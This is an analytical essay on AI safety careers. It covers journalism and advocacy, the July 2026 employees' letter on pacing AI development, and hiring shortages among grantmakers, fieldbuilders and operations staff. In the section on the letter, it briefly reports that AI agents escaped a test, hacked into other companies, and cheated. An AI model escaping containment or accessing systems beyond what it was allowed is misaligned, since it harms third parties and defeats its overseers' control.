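Lawmakers began to form views about AI, and some wrote bills, which companies then lobbied against. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, its author and several advocacy groups began work on a narrower bill, SB 53. According to 80,000 Hours, major developers fought over its definitions and scope until the final hours. The sponsors dropped the requirement for independent audits and limited the bill to the largest companies, and the governor signed it in September 2025.

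Organised lobbying weakens the argument for caution about speaking publicly. In 2017 advocates could keep quiet and still raise the issue later, but if they keep quiet once a legislature is voting on a bill, they leave the companies to explain it.

Donors also began to pay for media. The video producer Rational Animations has spent about $4.4 million. The Tarbell Fellowship offered reporters in its 2025 cohort $50,000 and a nine-month placement at an outlet such as *Time* or *The Guardian*. Mox has announced a paid three-month fellowship for 20 makers of AI safety videos and podcasts. The fellowships make it easier to get started, but nobody has promised to pay the fellows afterwards.

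### The case 80,000 Hours makes now

80,000 Hours is still lukewarm about most journalism. It thinks much of it has minimal impact because outlets race to publish what readers would have learned a day later anyway. The US government expected American reporting jobs to fall by 9% between 2021 and 2031, from about 47,100. Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that her median story might get 15,000 to 20,000 readers and a weak one 2,000, but that even 2,000 could be worthwhile if the right person was among them.

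It is more enthusiastic about advocacy. In its review of the path, Beard (2026) reports a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. He also heard that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find great candidates, partly because the field has long attracted analytical people who prefer research. One expert told him, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages."

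The Tarbell employee goes further, claiming that grantmakers value an additional AI journalist more than an additional policy or technical researcher. A colleague had estimated that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full time. Career changers need this comparison between journalism and research, but the employee doesn't name the grantmakers and made the claim while inviting people to apply for the fellowship.

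Whether to choose communications work depends largely on what is holding progress back. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices already exist, and that companies and governments don't apply them because most people who shape AI policy don't believe there is a problem. If so, another paper will change little until somebody persuades those people. That seems plausible for simple measures, such as making companies report serious incidents. It's less plausible for an international slowdown, since nobody has a reliable way to check whether every developer is complying. Even if a president were persuaded to want such an agreement, more technical work would be needed to verify compliance.

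Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, also chose advocacy as one of two areas to examine closely. He picked areas that looked promising and were feasible to review, so his choice is only modest evidence that advocacy is better than the alternatives.

### What a viewer-minute measures

Video is the easiest kind of communication to count. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much attention each dollar bought on different channels. They multiplied views by the length of each video and the share of it that people watched, which they assumed was 33% unless a creator gave them better data. They then adjusted for quality:

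adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for an average person and higher for influential viewers. Fidelity covers the importance of the message and how well a video conveys it, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches the one the person making the estimate most wants people to hear. The costs include unpaid work at market rates, minus any income from advertising and sponsors.

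Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing time per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and paying YouTube to promote a video would buy about 8. Those two figures are unadjusted and leave out the cost of making the video, so the gap depends partly on the weights used in the adjustment.

The weights can easily affect a video's score more than the data does. Abramovitch and Chen expected audience weights between 0.1 and 100, and fidelity weights between 0.01 and 10. Each range covers a factor of a thousand, so two people who watched the same video could in principle give it scores that differ by a factor of a million.

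The data were questionable too. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short videos about AI, said his score should be 389, not 18. He thought the authors had underestimated how long people watched his videos by an order of magnitude and listed his costs as $24,000 instead of $8,000. Abramovitch replied that the cost should really be $26,000, because Trazzi had worked for weeks without pay. If Trazzi is right about the viewing time and Abramovitch about the cost, the score would be about 120, more than six times the published one.

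A Forum user called lucia pointed out that the estimate measures what people watch, not what changes in the world. Better data would not fix this. Suppose one person watches a two-hour podcast and does nothing, while a congressional aide watches for five minutes and asks for a briefing. The first viewer adds 24 times as many raw minutes, and the aide would rank higher only if the minutes were weighted by a guess about the aide's importance.

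Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three people also told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, which is more direct evidence of impact than viewing time. Three careers could easily be worth more than millions of minutes of idle viewing, but an informal survey like this is far more likely to include people who entered the field because of the videos than viewers who lost interest.

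Abramovitch and Chen also measured the average return on past spending, but a donor or a new creator needs to know the marginal return. A new AI safety channel may mostly attract people who already watch the existing ones. Abramovitch and Chen acknowledged this difference between average and marginal returns, and didn't think their results should cause large shifts in funding. Mox nevertheless advertised its fellowship with a figure of about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar.

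### Applications and polls

*Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* mentions more than 2,000 fellowship applications for staff to vet. That shows how many people want to report on AI, but not how many fellows get newsroom jobs afterwards or whether their stories change anything.

In a *Washington Post* poll, 51% of voters trusted neither party on AI, while 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that voters are still open to persuasion. By November 2026, AI was an electoral issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

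The exit poll can't show why voters answered as they did. A voter who was angry that a data centre had raised her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. Campaigners may have changed some minds, but job losses and news about hacking may have too, and a single poll can't separate their effects.

### How blunt should the message be?

Communicators disagree about whether to warn people plainly that AI could kill everyone or to concentrate on narrower problems that officials already accept.

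Nate Soares of MIRI, which turned to communications in 2024, prefers the blunt approach. He compares AI to a bridge that engineers believe could collapse. Even if they disagreed about whether the chance was small or very large, the authorities would close the bridge at once, and nobody would begin the safety notice by praising the better commutes it could bring. On this view, mild language is misleading because officials who hear calls for "oversight" and "security measures" will assume that ordinary oversight and security are enough. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that AI executives sound moderate in public and are terrified in private. If that's true, officials are reacting to a milder version of what the experts believe.

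The best argument for narrower messages is that most laws need support from people who don't fear extinction from AI. In 2025 a coalition of child safety campaigners, artists, state officials and AI safety groups defeated a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. The coalition might never have formed if the safety groups had insisted that everyone agree about superintelligence first. Lawmakers' staff also have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting can make other groups lose access.

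The paper also warns that too much caution can lead advocates to play down a serious danger. It argues that most movements need some people who bargain inside institutions and others who try to shift public opinion. One person can struggle to do both, because a lobbyist who wants another meeting next week has a reason to be tactful that a writer with her own audience doesn't.

The history of open letters suggests that bluntness doesn't always put people off. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares who signed them. In 2023 one letter called for a pause in AI development, and Elon Musk was one of the few leaders of AI companies to sign it. Company leaders did sign a statement the same year that emphasised the risk of extinction, apparently because it didn't ask for any restrictions.

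A randomised experiment could test the effect of wording on voters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read a blunt warning and another 1,000 read a narrow one, and that 45% of the first group and 40% of the second then support a new law. The uncertainty in the difference, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

The true advantage of the blunt message could therefore be from under 1 point to over 9 points. Even a much larger experiment would only show what voters say just after reading, not whether they remember the message on election day or how a senator's adviser would react to it.

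### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

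In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended the letter's wording. People could sign if they thought the world should prepare to slow down, even if they disagreed about when to do it or how bad the risks were. Soares approved of parts of the letter but accused it of "softpedaling". He disliked the phrase "emerging risks" because a signatory could take it to mean the end of humanity while a reader could take it to mean the latest hacking incident. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it was the right choice.

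The letter's ambiguity did bring in people with very different views. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, the signatories disagree. One OpenAI employee wrote that the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development, while another said he wasn't in favour of stopping. An official who reads the letter learns that both are worried, but not what either would support once the tools exist.

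The letter usefully made private worries public. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said it helped establish "common knowledge", meaning that people know others share their concern and know that the others know it too. An employee who sees her own chief scientist on the list can raise the subject at work more safely. Anonymous signatures help less, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories had withheld their names in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day.

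The letter is poor evidence of what AI workers in general believe. Mowshowitz quotes a count, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The other employees may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter. But the signatories included many of the most senior researchers, who know more than most about how fast the work is moving.

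Later events are much harder to attribute to the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into other companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested pacing AI development in an interview on the day the letter came out, so the letter can hardly have persuaded him. Anthropic endorsed the letter, but had already argued for similar tools in June. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk' before Altman's White House* adds that a deadline in one of President Trump's executive orders on AI was days away.

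The same problem affects later events. In September the sponsors of three state AI laws described AI agents' cheating and hacking as a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*, a Turkish report that also describes Coxon's resignation, says three House Democrats asked for Congress to stay in session until it had acted on AI. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to halt dangerous projects and said his company was delaying work on a new model by at least six weeks.

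Amodei had signed the letter, so he may have felt some pressure to act on it. But by then there had been more incidents and an election in which AI mattered. To credit the letter with the delay, one would have to know what Anthropic would have done after those events if there had been no letter.

An earlier letter had a clearer result. More than 3,000 Google employees signed it in 2018, and it stopped the company's work on AI for military targeting. They asked their employer to end one project, which Google could do without waiting for its rivals. Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, so that success may not have lasted.

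### Can journalists reduce AI risk and stay independent?

80,000 Hours says it is "especially excited" about journalism that informs people about the ideas of effective altruism, and hopes more people interested in those ideas will become columnists. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists Tarbell alongside programmes that train safety researchers. A reader could reasonably question whether a reporter who came through this route is covering the AI safety movement independently.

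The Tarbell employee answered that good journalism starts with questions and that people who want to promote a particular solution should do something else. In the same post, the employee complained that many outlets treated talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. A commenter objected that doubting rapid AI progress is a valid opinion and that it would be a huge mistake to support only reporters who reject that view. The employee agreed that this was fair.

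An adviser can recommend a neglected subject without compromising a reporter, as editors routinely do. The reporter's independence is at risk if the adviser counts the career as a success only when the stories support a certain conclusion. If a reporter finds that an AI safety nonprofit has misused its money, or that a famous warning rests on a bad experiment, she should publish, even if the story harms a cause that she and her funder care about. 80,000 Hours partly recognises this by suggesting that a reporter could specialise in investigating charities. Outlets should also tell readers who pays for a fellow, as critics asked of the fellowships in Congress.

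A good reporter will sometimes make work on AI risk more difficult. Advisers can still expect journalism to help on average if they think accurate information makes governments and companies behave better. Someone who can't accept occasionally hindering that work would be happier in advocacy.

### Who should choose communications

80,000 Hours recommends journalism and advocacy only to people who are unusually well suited to them. It advises people with technical skills in AI to look outside journalism because they probably have better options. Advocacy can suit them if they also enjoy dealing with people, because lawmakers find a former employee of a leading AI company more credible. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that candidates overestimate how much technical expertise they need.

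The best candidates may not work on AI yet. A former congressional aide who knows which colleague can block a bill would take years to become a decent machine learning researcher, but could be useful to an advocacy group immediately. So could someone who has run a successful campaign on data privacy or animal welfare. There still aren't many jobs, and 80,000 Hours suggests that people without such experience first spend a year in legislative work, public relations or another kind of campaigning. It also warns that moving from government to advocacy is usually easier than moving back.

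Journalism is easier to try, since a beginner can write a blog or pitch articles to small outlets without an advanced degree. Anyone who might want a government job later should choose her subjects carefully, because a future employer can read everything she publishes.

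## Which roles are hardest to fill?

Advisers often recommend a path because its employers struggle to hire. In late April 2026, Weronika Zurek collected every post and document she could find about hiring in AI safety from roughly the previous three years. Her review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggests that many of the worst shortages are outside the six paths, among grantmakers, fieldbuilders and senior operations staff. The main exception is the shortage of senior technical researchers.

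### What Zurek could and couldn't find out

Zurek left out posts that seemed unreliable, out of date or already covered elsewhere. She drew on her unpublished interviews with five senior operations professionals and talked to several people in other jobs. She published a list of her sources, *Hiring landscape in AI safety*.

She acknowledges that she had been in AI safety for only four months and that a few people and organisations had written most of what she read. Coefficient Giving's staff supplied much of the material on grantmaking, and MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd, supplied much of the rest. MATS trains researchers, so it knows more about what research teams want than about what lobbying groups want.

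The biggest gap in the hiring evidence is in policy, one of the highest-ranked paths. Zurek found almost nothing public about what policy employers need. They may have plenty of good applicants, or they may just not write about their vacancies on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Grantmakers

Julian Hazell, who used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers, according to Zurek. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $500 million, the average is somewhere between

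$500 million / 60 ≈ $8 million and $500 million / 30 ≈ $17 million

per person. Few other jobs give someone in their twenties so much money to direct, but this is an average for people who already do the work, and one more hire would add much less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new grantmaker recommends $10 million of grants in her first year. Colleagues or other funders would have paid for $6 million of them at about the same time. Another $3 million would have gone out a year late, and the delay would have cost 30% of its value. The last $1 million would never have reached anything as good. Her contribution is then worth

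$1 million + 30% × $3 million = $1.9 million

Even this estimate may be too high, because it treats all the grants as equally good, and funders tend to make the most obviously good ones first. On the other hand, it leaves out the value of funders' advice. According to 80,000 Hours, Hazell suggested that IAPS, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. IAPS had already considered the idea, but his encouragement and a grant led it to go ahead.

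80,000 Hours expects the shortage to get worse, which helps explain the "key bottleneck" label. It guesses that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total by mid-2026. It also cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, people would have to decide how to allocate $1.85 billion a year.

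The grantmaker shortage is partly a forecast about money that donors haven't yet given, but funders are already hiring. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled over the same period. Zurek guesses that funders may not be able to grow much faster without lowering their standards. If she's right, many more good applicants wouldn't end the shortage quickly, because someone would have to train them.

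People disagree about how much experience grantmaking requires. 80,000 Hours describes it as a job people usually reach after building expertise elsewhere, but Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school. Critics have complained that the people who fund AI policy work have rarely done any. A grantmaker told Zurek that advocacy experience teaches less than one might think, because even advocates seldom find out which of their actions worked. Zurek points out that this grantmaker had also started young. If nobody can tell which policy work succeeds, it's also hard to know whether funders' young hires are choosing well.

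### Fieldbuilders

80,000 Hours uses the example of BlueDot Impact to argue for fieldbuilding. BlueDot has a team of seven, and its courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those people 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member.

But the answer depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, which is an assumption. At 1%, BlueDot would be responsible for about ten careers, or between one and two per employee. An eighth employee would probably add fewer than the first seven did on average, because the courses already exist.

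Coefficient Giving asked several hundred people in the field what had led them there, and over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors. The survey doesn't settle how much these projects contributed, because some of those people would have entered the field anyway, and it left out people who took a course and then did something else.

80,000 Hours has better evidence that fieldbuilding is short of people. Thousands of people applied to one round of IAPS's policy fellowship, but only a few qualified candidates applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos, which trains the leaders of student AI safety groups, has found that most of them go into research instead of fieldbuilding.

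Pay and status probably explain some of the difficulty in filling fieldbuilding roles. The median technical job pays more, and helping to organise a fellowship is less prestigious than advising a senator. Someone who doesn't mind lower pay and status has an advantage, because they put other candidates off. She may mind later, however, and 80,000 Hours thinks it's easier to move from research or policy into fieldbuilding than to move back.

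A fieldbuilder's value also depends on whom she brings in. Kairos and Constellation, which runs fellowships and a shared office, estimate that programmes will train around 300 fellows outside research in 2026, less than a sixth of the number in research. Persuading an experienced manager to join could let a team expand, while helping one more student compete for a junior research job may achieve very little.

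80,000 Hours calls fieldbuilding a key bottleneck, and it counts its own career advice as fieldbuilding. It says leaders throughout the field broadly agree with this assessment, but it hasn't published how many it asked.

### Operations staff, managers and founders

Zurek distinguishes "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as running a programme. Employers can usually hire outsiders for hard operations, but for soft operations they usually want people who know AI safety well.

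Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are the hardest people to find. An organisation without one may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise afford. Employers want someone both experienced and committed to reducing AI risk, but Zurek says they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who lack the commitment. Research fellowships are the usual way to learn about the field and prove commitment, but they tend to reject people without research skills.

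A shortage of leaders is harder to detect. If a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of a sense of duty, and the vacancy disappears even though the organisation still lacks a good director. Zurek has heard of a few organisations that searched for a leader for a long time, but she found no systematic data.

Zurek's count of job postings gives some idea of what these jobs involve. Of 349 leadership posts at 142 organisations, 52% were tagged as management, 36% as operations and only 9% as research. She expects the job board to miss many senior posts because organisations often fill them privately. Job-board data are therefore least reliable for some of the roles that employers say are hardest to fill.

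Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and she knows of no incubator that has published anything about a lack of promising founders. There may be enough promising founders but too little support for them. This fits 80,000 Hours' June 2026 list, which labels scaling organisations a key bottleneck but not founding new ones.

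### What leaders have asked for since 2018

Surveys of leaders show which shortages last. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (80,000 Hours, 2018) reports a survey of 37 people, mostly at effective altruism organisations. They chose up to six kinds of talent that their own organisation would need over the next five years, and up to six that the whole movement would need. Later surveys had different respondents and often different questions, so the table shows only rough changes.

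| Year | Who answered | Question | Most wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 37 leaders in effective altruism | What talent will we need over five years? | Operations and management for their own organisations, policy experts for the movement |
| 2019 | 33 people, many of them the same | The same | Management, setting priorities, research and policy, with operations sixth |
| 2023 | 19 AI safety experts | Which groups need more outreach? | Information security experts |
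| 2024 | 25 people at a leaders' meeting | How valuable is each skill to recruit, from 1 to 7? | Leadership and strategy (6.8) |
| 2025 | 38 heads of AI safety organisations | Who is hardest to find? | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know AI |

Operations changed rank the most, from the middle of the list in 2017 to the top in 2018 and sixth in 2019. 80,000 Hours had published an article and two podcasts urging people to go into operations, which may have helped ease the shortage. But in 2019 respondents still named operations as a need more often for their own organisation than for the movement as a whole.

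Employers' experiences also differed. One person who hired operations staff for effective altruism organisations recalled getting more than 50 applications worth considering for one job in about 2018, the supposed peak of the shortage, but later accepted that other organisations were struggling to hire. 80,000 Hours dropped operations as a separate priority, partly because a broader path already covered it. In 2026, much the same work returned as a priority under scaling organisations.

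Demand for managers has been steadier. Management was near the top in 2018 and 2019 and was rated highly in 2024, and a good chief of staff has many of the same skills. Policy expertise has also come up repeatedly, but the early evidence for it is weaker than it looks because most of the people who named it were guessing about other organisations' needs. In 2018, 23 people said the movement needed policy experts, while only seven said their own organisation did.

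Organisers can also miss a shortage by not asking about it. The 2018 survey listed 23 kinds of talent, from web development to philosophy, but left out information security, although Open Philanthropy had been trying to hire a security expert for months. In a 2023 survey by Justen, Base and Li, security experts ranked first among groups needing more outreach, but the survey did not ask whom anyone planned to hire. One reader asked whether the organisations expected to employ ten security experts themselves or hoped that someone else would.

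Because of who was surveyed, these surveys show what leaders of nonprofits wanted much better than what a ministry or a frontier company wanted. In comments under *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities*, the write-up of the 2019 survey, the organisers explained that they had invited people who shaped the effective altruism movement's overall direction. A commenter estimated that about 80% of respondents worked in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The 2018 group included one person from OpenAI, one from DeepMind and nobody listed as working for a government.

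Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* has a similar problem, because the forum's organisers chose attendees partly for their work on branding and funding. That may be one reason media skills scored well. The question also covered the whole effective altruism movement, including animal welfare and global health. The 2025 survey is more useful for AI careers because it asked only people who ran organisations working on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* gives their most common answers but not how many people gave each one.

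### Does "hard to fill" mean "choose this"?

Rethink Priorities also asked how much money an organisation would need to receive to accept its second-choice candidate instead of its first, or to leave the job empty. These were the average answers:

| | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice instead of nobody | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

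In both columns the upper figure is about a third of the lower one. On these averages, a hire adds about a third of the job's value if the employer has an ordinary second choice, and all of it if no other candidate is acceptable. A severe shortage therefore makes a hire about three times as valuable. For the invented grantmaker, the $1.9 million would apply if nobody else could do the job, and it would fall to about $600,000 if there were a typical runner-up.

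A threefold difference is a good reason to take shortages seriously, but personal fit can easily outweigh it. Someone who would be four times as good at research as at operations should probably do research, even if operations is very short of people and the two jobs are equally important. The figures are also very rough. Answers to a single question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions hard to understand.

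The same survey helps explain why jobs stay open when competent people apply. Its median value for a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring one. An employer that misses its first choice may therefore reasonably restart its search instead of hiring its second.

In another hypothetical case, 300 people apply for a job running a fellowship, three meet the employer's standard, and one is hired. The average applicant's chance was 1 in 300, but each of the three good candidates had a 1 in 3 chance and may well have other offers. The employer can justifiably complain of a shortage of good candidates even as the 297 others justifiably complain that there are no jobs. A newcomer can learn little from these complaints until she knows whether she meets the standard.

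80,000 Hours found that readers had misunderstood the term "talent gaps", and added a warning to the 2018 survey the following April. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* explains that Benjamin Todd preferred "skill bottlenecks", because organisations lacked particular skills rather than capable people in general. He also said that a bottleneck didn't mean it was easy to get hired.

A shortage can end before a newcomer has trained to fill it. Web developers were in significant demand in the effective altruism movement in 2016, but two years later none of the respondents named web development as something the movement would need. Someone who began a three-year computing degree to meet that demand would have finished too late, at least for work within the movement. Shortages of senior managers last longer because experience takes years to acquire, which also means a student can't do much about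 them soon.

People who already have a scarce skill are in a much better position. Several leaders in the 2025 survey said that one to three years of building relevant skills, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. A civil servant or a Mandarin speaker can therefore find out within months whether employers want to hire them.

### Are employers looking in too small a circle?

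Zurek wrote that there were "close to no pools" of people outside AI safety with fieldbuilding experience, apart from organisers of effective altruism groups. A commenter found this astounding, because the environmental, labour and civil rights movements have recruited and trained people for generations. The commenter said the Sierra Club alone had about four million members and chapters in every US state. They suggested that employers who couldn't find experienced organisers were perhaps looking in the wrong places, or were happy with the people they already knew.

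Zurek had already told another reader that such people existed but were hard to find, because they shared no professional network and rarely had "fieldbuilding" in their job titles. That explains why a quick search fails, but a recruiter could instead look for people who have run training programmes or built up local branches of a campaign.

Zurek's stronger argument is that fieldbuilders need to know the organisations, the people and the risks well enough to judge what is missing, and that reading groups can't teach this. Yet she had previously organised an effective altruism community and wrote her review after four months in AI safety. A full-time fellowship, a mentor and a move to the Bay Area helped her, and she says she can't imagine managing without something similar. Her case suggests that the right person can learn a great deal in months if somebody funds them.

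Location also limits who can apply. Another commenter pointed out that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States, Britain and the EU, and that the few open to applicants anywhere are usually technical. Some government jobs have to exclude foreigners, but a nonprofit that runs online courses could hire a programme manager in Nairobi.

Employers have some reason to be cautious about experienced hires from outside the community. The grantmaker told Zurek that these hires didn't always work out. Nobody seems to have published how often they fail, or how often young insiders fail in the same jobs. An organisation that has spent a year looking for a head of operations could offer an experienced outsider a three-month paid trial, with someone to teach her about AI safety, and publish how it went.
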